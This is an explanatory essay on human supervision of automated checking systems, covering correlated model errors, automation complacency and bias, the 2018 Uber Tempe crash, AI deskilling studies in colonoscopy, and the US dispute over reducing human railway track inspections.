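Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with an unusual kind of tumour. If each hospital has its own reader, and each reader independently has a 30 percent chance of missing the tumour, they will miss about 30 tumours in total, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 40. Suppose instead that all the hospitals use the same model, and there is a 30 percent chance that it cannot recognise this kind of tumour at all. The expected number of misses is still 30, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100.

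More generally, if N checkers each miss an event with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of misses is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

In the example, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 4.6 if errors are independent and 46 if they are identical. People's errors are not fully independent either, because low prevalence makes most people more reluctant to report and radiologists learn to look for similar things. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the standard deviation to 15.

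Hospitals also discover the problem sooner with separate readers, because about 70 of them catch the tumour and can warn the rest. If the shared model misses it everywhere, each hospital eventually sees one late diagnosis, which looks like bad luck.

Real models are more likely to do worse on some group of cases than to miss the whole group. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a test of one version of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 200,000 mammograms from eight centres. The software's AUROC fell from 0.955 for the least dense breasts to 0.857 for the densest. This weakness would probably put women with dense breasts at a disadvantage in every clinic using that version. But dense tissue also hides tumours from radiologists, so replacing a radiologist with the software would not necessarily make those women worse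 off.

One practical advantage of a shared error is that an organisation can find it once and correct it everywhere. A hospital learns very little from one late diagnosis, but if 100 hospitals each have one and someone collects the cases, the pattern is obvious. The developer can then change the threshold or update the model at every site, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of people.

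Updating a model does not fix every weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was almost unchanged, at 45.0 percent with the older version and 44.5 percent with the newer one.

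Standardisation also helps when differences between people cause misses. If some inspectors catch nearly every defect and others catch few, a model with a steady, moderately high detection rate can protect the people or equipment that would have depended on a weak inspector. This works best when the target is well defined, conditions at each site resemble those in which developers tested the model, and someone still checks a sample of cleared cases. For events that nobody anticipated, a group of checkers who differ from one another is safer, because at least one of them is more likely to notice.

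## What happens to people who supervise a reliable automated monitor?

An organisation that does not trust software to work alone usually asks a person to supervise it, whether the software reads mammograms or runs commands on a computer. The supervisor then has a monitoring task too, watching for the software's rare mistakes. These mistakes become rarer as the software improves, and the supervisor usually has other work to do.

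### Watching an automatic watcher

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman studied the vigilance decrement in the 1970s and later turned to this problem. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

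Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The automation usually detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel but also to catch any faults the automation missed, since it was not fully reliable.

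For one group, the automation caught the same number of faults every ten minutes, 14 of 16 for half of the people and 9 of 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with varying automation were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Both groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the varying group did not catch more faults by neglecting those tasks.

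For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a total failure. People who were used to constant automation then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the other group.

Participants in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They were therefore able to see the failures, but often weren't looking at the gauges when they had other tasks to do.

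Surprisingly, among people whose automation had constant reliability, those whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two. But the subgroups were small, so a moderate effect of reliability itself could easily have gone undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, because people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine always behaves the same way.

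A supervisor's inattention can cancel out an improvement in the machine. If the machine catches a share s of events and the supervisor catches a share h of those it misses, then

combined detection rate = s + (1 − s) × h

Suppose an organisation replaces a machine that catches 9 of 16 faults with one that catches 14. If its supervisors caught 80 percent of the faults the old machine missed but catch only 30 percent of those the new one misses, the machine and supervisors together catch about 91 percent of all faults both before and after the change.

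We should expect people to pay somewhat less attention to a task once it is automated, since freeing their attention for other work is a large part of the reason to automate it. In a companion experiment in the 1992 report, automating the steering helped people monitor the gauges, at least until they had practiced enough not to need the help. But people noticed only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities in whichever task the computer was doing.

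In these experiments, unlike in most workplaces, the automation failed every few minutes and its supervisors had only ten minutes' practice. A real system may fail once a month, and its supervisor may have years of experience. Rarer failures would probably make detection worse because of the low-prevalence effect. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also confirmed that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention.

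### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash second by second.

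The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact. They wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms and relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving.

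The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and an in-car camera recorded her looking down towards it for nearly a third of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to avoid hitting her.

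The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. The cars had inward-facing cameras that could have shown whether she watched the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Even with infrequent checks, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year.

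About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person used to record unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record these events on a tablet, which required looking away from the road.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Uber's lack of protection against complacency, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Investigators had also found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

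We can't conclude from one crash that automation caused the distraction, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. But a driver steering by hand through city streets would find it very hard to look down for a third of the trip. The automation made this possible, and problems were too rare to discourage it.

### Rare checking can be sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a supervisor can miss a failure without being complacent. Every check takes time away from other work, so a sensible person checks a reliable machine only occasionally, and the machine will sometimes fail between checks. On their view, supervisors are complacent only if they check less often than the best schedule requires.

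Suppose a machine fails silently once every 100 hours on average. Each check takes one minute, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing 50 minutes of work. If the supervisor checks every t hours, a failure lasts t ÷ 2 hours on average before the next check. The total cost, in minutes of work per hour, is

cost = 1 ÷ t + (1 ÷ 100) × 50 × (t ÷ 2)

The combined loss from checking and from failures is lowest, at one minute per hour, when the supervisor checks every two hours. It rises to 2.1 minutes per hour if the supervisor checks every half hour, mostly because of wasted checks, or every eight hours, mostly because of harm from failures. If the machine failed only a quarter as often, the best interval would double to four hours.

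Failures still run for an hour on average when a supervisor follows the two-hour schedule. If an accident happens in that hour, an investigator may well call the supervisor complacent, even though checking more often would not have been worthwhile. Only the supervisor who checks every eight hours is complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

Researchers who want to identify complacency therefore need to measure how people check, rather than only count the failures they miss. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the example above, the best strategy there does not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently, so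 they were not simply following the best strategy. But their checking became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

An employer can ask supervisors who check too rarely to check more often. But if they already check at a sensible rate, more checking means neglecting other work, so the employer needs to make checks quicker and easier or make failures easier to notice.

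The objection does little to excuse what happened in Tempe. On a city street, a hazard can develop in seconds and kill someone, so the best interval between looks at the road is very short. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A driver who glanced up only once every 26.5 seconds would notice in time about one in seven hazards that allowed four seconds for a response.

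Her experience may have suggested that the risk was small. But even if all 73 earlier trips had gone smoothly, that would be consistent with a dangerous failure on as many as one trip in 25. People who supervise a reliable system rarely see enough failures to estimate how often it fails.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

A supervisor can also examine a case closely and still repeat the machine's mistake. This is called automation bias. People either act on a wrong suggestion or fail to act because the machine has not flagged anything.

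Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

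| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see little advantage in experience. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

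The figures do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice. The experiment used no AI system, the readings affected no patients, and 30 percent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists read without one. Correct suggestions may have helped produce the figures near 80 percent. If so, wrong suggestions did less harm, compared with unaided reading, than the table implies. A radiologist who chose the wrong category also did not necessarily miss a cancer.

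However, such frequent errors gave readers a chance to become suspicious, and they would have less reason to doubt software that is nearly always right. Still, radiologists in MASAI often overruled the highest risk scores from real software. They may find it easier to reject an alarm, knowing that most alarms are false, than to reject a specific diagnosis or keep searching an image that the software has passed.

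In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten radiologists and other readers from NHS breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Even so, at the rates in this study, readers who see the software's output would be a much weaker check on it than their unaided performance suggests. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers. Readers working alone would catch about seven of those ten, while readers who saw the software's output would catch about four. The share of all cancers missed by both software and reader would rise from about 3 to 6 percent. Readers could still do better overall with the software, because they would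 need to find only three or four more of the other 90 cancers to compensate.

This tendency also occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second radiologist who knows the first one's conclusion may therefore have the same problem.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In a recent trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose advice was unaltered. This is consistent with the conclusion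 that training does not prevent the bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training had helped.

### Did AI make Polish endoscopists worse?

The effects on attention and judgement occur while the machine is in use. Bainbridge also predicted that people who only supervise a machine would lose the ability to do its job, a loss now called deskilling. The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

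In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software to detect polyps, which include the growths called adenomas. The software was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

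Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. Detection fell at all four centres. The overall drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

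At almost the same time as the software was introduced, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other reasons for an examination. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software's introduction to 1,382 after it. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even with no change in the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for what they could, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

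They also did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect detection. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

Chance may also have exaggerated the decline. It was largest at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, which fell from 39.7 to about 28 percent. An unusually high figure is often partly luck and tends to fall when measured again, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

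Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the software on and 22.4 percent with it off during the same period. Before the software arrived, they had found adenomas in 28.4 percent, though the difference between that and 25.3 percent could be due to chance. Both later rates could be lower because the patients changed or because doctors searched less carefully. Less careful searching would lower the rate even with the software on, because the software can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

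The study gives little sign that doctors missed dangerous growths more often. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost identical before and after (0.062 and 0.063), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out an important change in either direction.

If the decline is real, it is more likely a change of habit than a loss of skill, because three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for it to mark something. A habit might reverse within weeks if the software were removed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining, but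 the study did not follow doctors for long enough to show which had occurred.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable explanation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the software fails or is unavailable. This is plausible, but better exposure of the bowel should also have helped doctors find adenomas without the software, and they found fewer.

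The result may also partly explain why colonoscopy trials showed large benefits from AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual without AI because they were also using it on other patients. Part of the apparent benefit would then come from the comparison group's worse performance. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. In their published reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

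### A three-year study in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in performance. Their hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The researchers tracked each group's results with a cumulative sum, a running tally that shows whether performance is rising or falling.

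Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before using the software continued to improve when they worked without it. Those who had started below 25 percent did better with the software but showed no significant change without it. On this evidence, regular use of the software did not reduce either group's unaided detection, and the better doctors may have learned from it to detect more on their own.

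The study is larger and much longer than the Polish one, but it took place at one centre, the researchers did not assign patients to rooms at random, and they left out examinations by beginners, who may have the most to lose. After exclusions and matching, they analysed only 4,712 of 18,962 patients. The same doctors worked in both kinds of room, so the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. Doctors may have improved because they gained three more years of experience, and they might have improved more without the software.

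*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. The Polish paper does not report this, and all of its doctors were experienced.

### Henry and East's objection

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors had found more large adenomas, more high-grade ones (those closest to becoming cancer) and more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If they are right, the usual measure of success is misleading, because the share of patients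 found to have at least one adenoma can rise while doctors miss more of the dangerous growths.

The Japanese team pointed out in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without the software and 16 in the rooms with it. The share of patients with any advanced growth did not differ significantly, at 4.7 and 4.1 percent. The cancers also averaged about 2 centimetres across, and doctors seldom need software to see something that large. The team therefore thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way it had not measured.

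Some of the disagreement may come from how the two sides express the figures. The reply gives the rate of high-grade adenomas as 4.6 percent without the software and 3.0 percent with it, but the counts are 79 and 72. With 2,356 patients in each group, these would be 3.4 and 3.1 percent of patients, which are nearly the same. The published percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths doctors found. Doctors found many more small growths with the software, so the dangerous ones would make up a smaller share even if their number stayed the same.

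The difference in cancers does not disappear in this way. If each count stands for a separate patient, the rates are 1.3 and 0.7 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in 100. The difference is worth checking in other data, but the evidence for it is weaker than the P value of 0.001 that both sides quote would suggest.

The reply's best argument also raises a problem for the original study. If more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without the software, the two groups were less alike than the matching suggests, and comparisons between them are less trustworthy. The finding that unaided detection did not decline is more reliable, because it depends on the trend within one group. It would be wrong only if the mix of patients in those rooms changed over the three years and hid a decline.

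Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancers later. The Polish result is a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because the patients also changed. The Japanese result makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, at least among trained doctors who still work without the software some of the time.

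Both studies apply only partly to other monitoring jobs, because the endoscopists in both countries still handled the instrument themselves and did about half of their examinations without AI. A person who supervises software that clears cases on its own may go months without doing the original task. Research on aviation comes closer to this situation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study of airline pilots as evidence that heavy use of automation had weakened their manual flying skills.

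## What does the dispute over railway track inspection show?

US safety rules that date from 1971 require a person to inspect most busy main-line track twice a week. Railroads may run automated inspections as often as they like, but they need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to cut the human ones, as FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* explains. On 5 December 2025, the FRA granted a waiver open to all railroads (FRA, 2025). A railroad can now drop one of the two weekly inspections if it measures the track by machine at least once a month. Unlike rule-out in medicine, the waiver still has a person inspect every mile, but half as often.

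The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the union that represents track inspectors, also wants more automated inspection, but in addition to the existing human visits. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the machines can make up for the visits that railroads drop. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, a court ruling on an earlier waiver, Smith (2024) explains that BNSF, a large freight railroad, can use the machines with or without the waiver, so the regulator has to compare automation plus full human inspection with automation plus reduced human inspection. The court ordered the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), to expand BNSF's waiver, partly because the agency had demanded proof that the expansion would improve safety, while the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and consistent with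 safety.

### What a person and a geometry system each detect

Inspectors usually travel in a hi-rail vehicle, which can run on both roads and rails, and get out where something looks wrong. They look for rotten ties (the beams under the rails), loose fasteners, cracked joints, blocked drains, and places where water has washed away the ballast (the stones that support the track). They also check switches, where trains move from one track to another.

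The automated system in the waiver measures the track's shape, or geometry. Lasers, cameras and motion sensors on a railcar or locomotive record the distance between the rails, their relative height, and how far each rail strays sideways or up and down. Software flags places where the measurements fall outside legal limits. On one class of track, for example, the rail's surface may be at most 2 inches from the midpoint of a 62-foot straight line stretched along it. A person then reviews the flagged places and discards any caused by sensor errors.

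None of this requires machine learning, because the system compares measurements with fixed limits. Machine learning is more likely to be used when software inspects pictures of the track. BNSF uses cameras to inspect parts including joint bars, which connect lengths of rail, according to Interface Journal's *Moving to Performance-Based Automated Track Inspection*. The software has to recognise each part and then apply set rules to decide whether something is wrong. Developers now commonly train a model on labelled images to do the recognition. Railroads may submit camera data under the waiver, but the limits they must meet depend only on geometry. A trained model with an equally narrow task would leave the same gap.

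Railroads argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, said in The Gazette's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce track safety inspections* that track keeps its shape only as long as its components are doing their job. A rotten tie would then show up as a change in geometry, even though the machine cannot inspect the tie itself.

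That is often true, but the change may come late. In a field test that FRA published in 2017, at least one inspector spotted a place where a drainage pipe had apparently separated and water had washed away the ballast, which the geometry system did not flag. The researchers thought the damage might eventually distort the track enough for the system to detect it, but the risk of a derailment would grow in the meantime.

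People can miss hidden faults too. On 2 February 2026, a GO Transit commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station after the screws across nine consecutive ties had loosened, degraded or gone missing, which let the rail shift about 3.5 centimetres. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reports that the investigation found visual inspection cannot reliably show how firmly a screw still holds, and that faults that develop between yearly geometry tests are hard to catch. The union lists fasteners among the things only a person can detect, yet a monthly geometry run might have caught this fault if the rail had begun to move early enough.

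### A test of both on the same track

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes the field test in full. The test covered 11 miles of track in Virginia and 13 in Texas. At each site, four of the agency's inspectors rode over the track and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A geometry system also made four runs at each site, and a different human editor reviewed each run. An independent consultant then checked the track to establish where the real problems were. The averages below come from the individual results.

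| | Inspectors | Geometry system and editors |
|---|---|---|
| Share found of all places needing maintenance | 39% | 14% |
| Share found of safety-critical places involving geometry | 44% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate, if any maintenance need counts as real | 3% | 0.7% |
| False-alarm rate, if only safety-critical geometry counts as real | 11% | 0.8% |

The researchers found no overall difference in discriminability between the inspectors and the geometry system. Inspectors did better on maintenance problems in general, and the system did better on safety-critical geometry. But part of the system's advantage comes from the scoring. When only safety-critical geometry problems count as real, an inspector who correctly reports a rotten tie is scored as raising a false alarm. One inspector in Texas had 13 false alarms when all maintenance problems counted and 76 when only safety-critical geometry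 did.

The test conditions limited both methods. The inspectors had to stay in the vehicle, although they would normally get out to check. The geometry equipment was on a light hi-rail vehicle, which presses on the rails much less than a full-size railcar and so reveals less movement. The inspectors' results also varied widely. In Texas, the best inspector found 63 percent of the places needing maintenance and the weakest found 20 percent.

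The researchers noted that a high miss rate may be acceptable if inspections are frequent or defects develop slowly. Suppose an inspector has a 39 percent chance of spotting a defect on each visit, regardless of earlier visits. Finding it takes 2.6 visits on average, or about 9 days at two visits a week and 18 days at one. The extra nine days matter little for a slowly rotting tie but could matter a great deal for a washout. Inspecting twice a week instead of once does not help find a defect that nobody can see from the vehicle.

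Workload also affects what inspectors find. Three people died when an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track in Montana in 2021. Investigators said BNSF's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Railroads could cite the case as a reason to relieve inspectors of routine trips, or the union as a reason to employ more inspectors.

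### Each side counts different defects

Railroads emphasise how many geometry defects the machines find. The Gazette reports that in two years of testing at BNSF, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automation combined with reduced human inspection found 4.54. The Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* cites a test in which automation found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection.

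The union's president, Tony Cardwell, calls the technology "a glorified tape measure". BMWED says that automation can detect 26 percent of track defects and that only a person can detect the other 74 percent.

Data from pilot programmes at six large railroads help explain how both sides can cite such lopsided figures. MxV Rail, the AAR's research subsidiary, analysed the data, and the Reason Foundation, a think tank that supports the waiver, cited them in *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025).

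| Defects found by visual inspectors | Before the pilots | During the pilots, in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 422 | 238 |
| Other | 10,645 | 14,831 |
| Geometry as a share of the total | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The railroads compare only geometry defects, which leaves out more than 96 percent of the defects inspectors found. The union compares all defects, including thousands that the automated system was not designed to detect, which hides the system's advantage on geometry. Between 60 and 80 percent of the non-geometry defects were in switches and other special trackwork, which the system cannot inspect.

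The union's percentages are also unclear, because BMWED describes the 74 percent both as a share of all track defects and as a share of the defects that inspectors identify. These cannot both be right if the machine finds geometry defects that inspectors miss, since those would raise the machine's share of the total above 26 percent. Neither version matches the pilots, where more than 74 percent of the defects inspectors found were unrelated to geometry.

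The railroads' ratios do not seem typical either. Before cutting inspections under the new waiver, BNSF and Union Pacific had to submit recent inspection records to FRA. By the union's count, BNSF's machines had found 719 defects, compared with 156 geometry defects found by inspectors. At Union Pacific the figures were 35 and 16. The machines therefore found between two and five times as many geometry defects as inspectors, far below the railroads' ratios of 200 and 450. Some of this difference may come from dividing by miles inspected. An inspector who covers the same track twice a week will have a lower rate per mile than a machine that covers it less often, even if both find the same defects.

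### What the pilots established

On the pilot routes, geometry defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles, and derailments caused by main-line track defects fell from 11 to 3 a year. According to Reason Foundation, none of the three resulted from a type of defect the machines look for. Two happened while people were still inspecting the track twice a week, and one happened while the testing was inactive.

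The derailment counts, 11 and 3, are small. If each covers one year with similar traffic, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about six times in 100. The fall in geometry defects is much more convincing, because frequent measurement lets a railroad repair track before it exceeds the legal limits.

But frequent measurement would probably have reduced geometry defects even with two human visits a week. The pilots combined more machine runs with fewer visits, and several railroads never cut visits below the legal minimum, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The results are therefore good evidence for running the machines often, but much weaker evidence that human visits can safely be reduced.

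During the pilots, inspectors reported 39 percent more non-geometry defects. Railroads attribute such gains to inspectors having more time for switches and other equipment that the machines can't check. Inspectors' total time on the track supports this explanation, since it fell by only about a quarter when visits fell to one a week. Each remaining visit therefore probably lasted about 50 percent longer. However, inspectors would also report more defects if more had developed, perhaps because faults went longer without repair. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to inspect the same track independently and count the defects the regular inspectors had missed, as the consultant did in the field test.

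### What the regulator allowed

The AAR had asked for two visual inspections a month instead of two a week. The FRA allowed one a week, the most common frequency in the earlier test programmes, and will consider further cuts after the first year. The waiver lasts five years.

Railroads must run the geometry system over all main track and sidings in the programme every month. A qualified person must review the data, and every flag counts as a defect unless that person judges it to be an error. Staff then check each defect on the ground. The railroad must protect trains from serious defects immediately, for example by lowering the speed limit, and from all others within 24 hours. The AAR had proposed 48 and 72 hours. These time limits start only when the reviewer has validated the data. FRA requires prompt validation but sets no fixed deadline for it.

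The waiver also limits how many defects the machines may find on a railroad's track. Each stretch of track has a class that determines how fast trains may go. Here, a defect is a measurement bad enough to put the track in a lower class, and a "multiclass" defect drops it by at least two classes. A railroad may have no more than 2.0 defects and 0.1 multiclass defects per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to two visual inspections a week from the next inspection week until it is back within both. The AAR had wanted this to happen only after a railroad missed the limits for two consecutive months.

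Every month, railroads must report the defects found by machines and by people, any inspections they missed, and all derailments. FRA is to publish the reports with its own analysis. TTD, a federation of transport unions, opposes the cuts but considers these triggers and reporting rules stronger than those in BNSF's earlier waiver.

### Would the limits catch a defect the machine cannot see?

The railroad could remain within both limits and keep skipping the second weekly visit even if hundreds of ties rotted or bolts fell out of a switch, as long as the defects had not changed the track's geometry. The monthly runs also don't have to cover the diverging routes at switches.

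The monthly reports include defects that inspectors find, but no limit applies to these defects. FRA may pause the waiver over a safety concern even if a railroad meets every condition, so an official who noticed a rise in rotten ties could pause it. This safeguard depends on the official's judgement and on reports from inspectors who now visit half as often.

If a limit on visual defects were added, a railroad could meet it by inspecting less carefully. The geometry limits have a similar weakness, because a faulty sensor that misses defects lowers the score and makes the track appear better maintained. FRA guards against this by setting standards for the equipment, requiring a record that it was working during each run, and reserving the right to run its own measuring cars over the same track. Because the same measurements count as fewer defects at lower speed limits, FRA also forbids railroads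 to lower the limits just before a run and then raise them again without making repairs.

The limits also leave plenty of room for track condition to decline. In April 2026, machines at another large railroad, CSX, found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). That is 0.22 per 100 miles, so the rate could increase almost ninefold before CSX reached the limit of 2.0.

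Each railroad decides how to group its lines, and that choice greatly affects how easily it exceeds the defect limit. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group. Four multiclass defects in one complete run would leave it within the limit, even if all four were on the same short line. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles into ten groups, averaging 220 miles each. One multiclass defect in a group of that size gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit. With equally good track, Union Pacific is therefore much more likely than CSX to have to restore the second visit. Small groups reveal local trouble sooner, but railroads have an incentive to choose large ones because those are less likely to exceed the limit.

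### The first months under the waiver

Union Pacific began operating under the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began on its southern territory on 5 April. CSX followed on 1 July, and BNSF was due to add its northern territory on 5 July. The union estimated that nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track would then be under the waiver.

In the first monthly reports, people found about 3,573 defects and machines found 454, according to BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). (The union's website gives lower figures for the first month, which add up to about 3,170 and 247.) The union takes the gap as evidence against the waiver, but inspectors were already finding far more defects than the machines before the waiver began, because they look for many more kinds. A rise in serious defects or derailments after the cuts would be stronger evidence.

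The union also points out that inspectors found defects on track the machines had already covered. This would mean the machines had failed only if these were geometry defects that already existed when the machines passed. The defects that machines report also need checking. At CSX, inspectors sent to verify the April defects could not find 33 percent of them. Some were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train.

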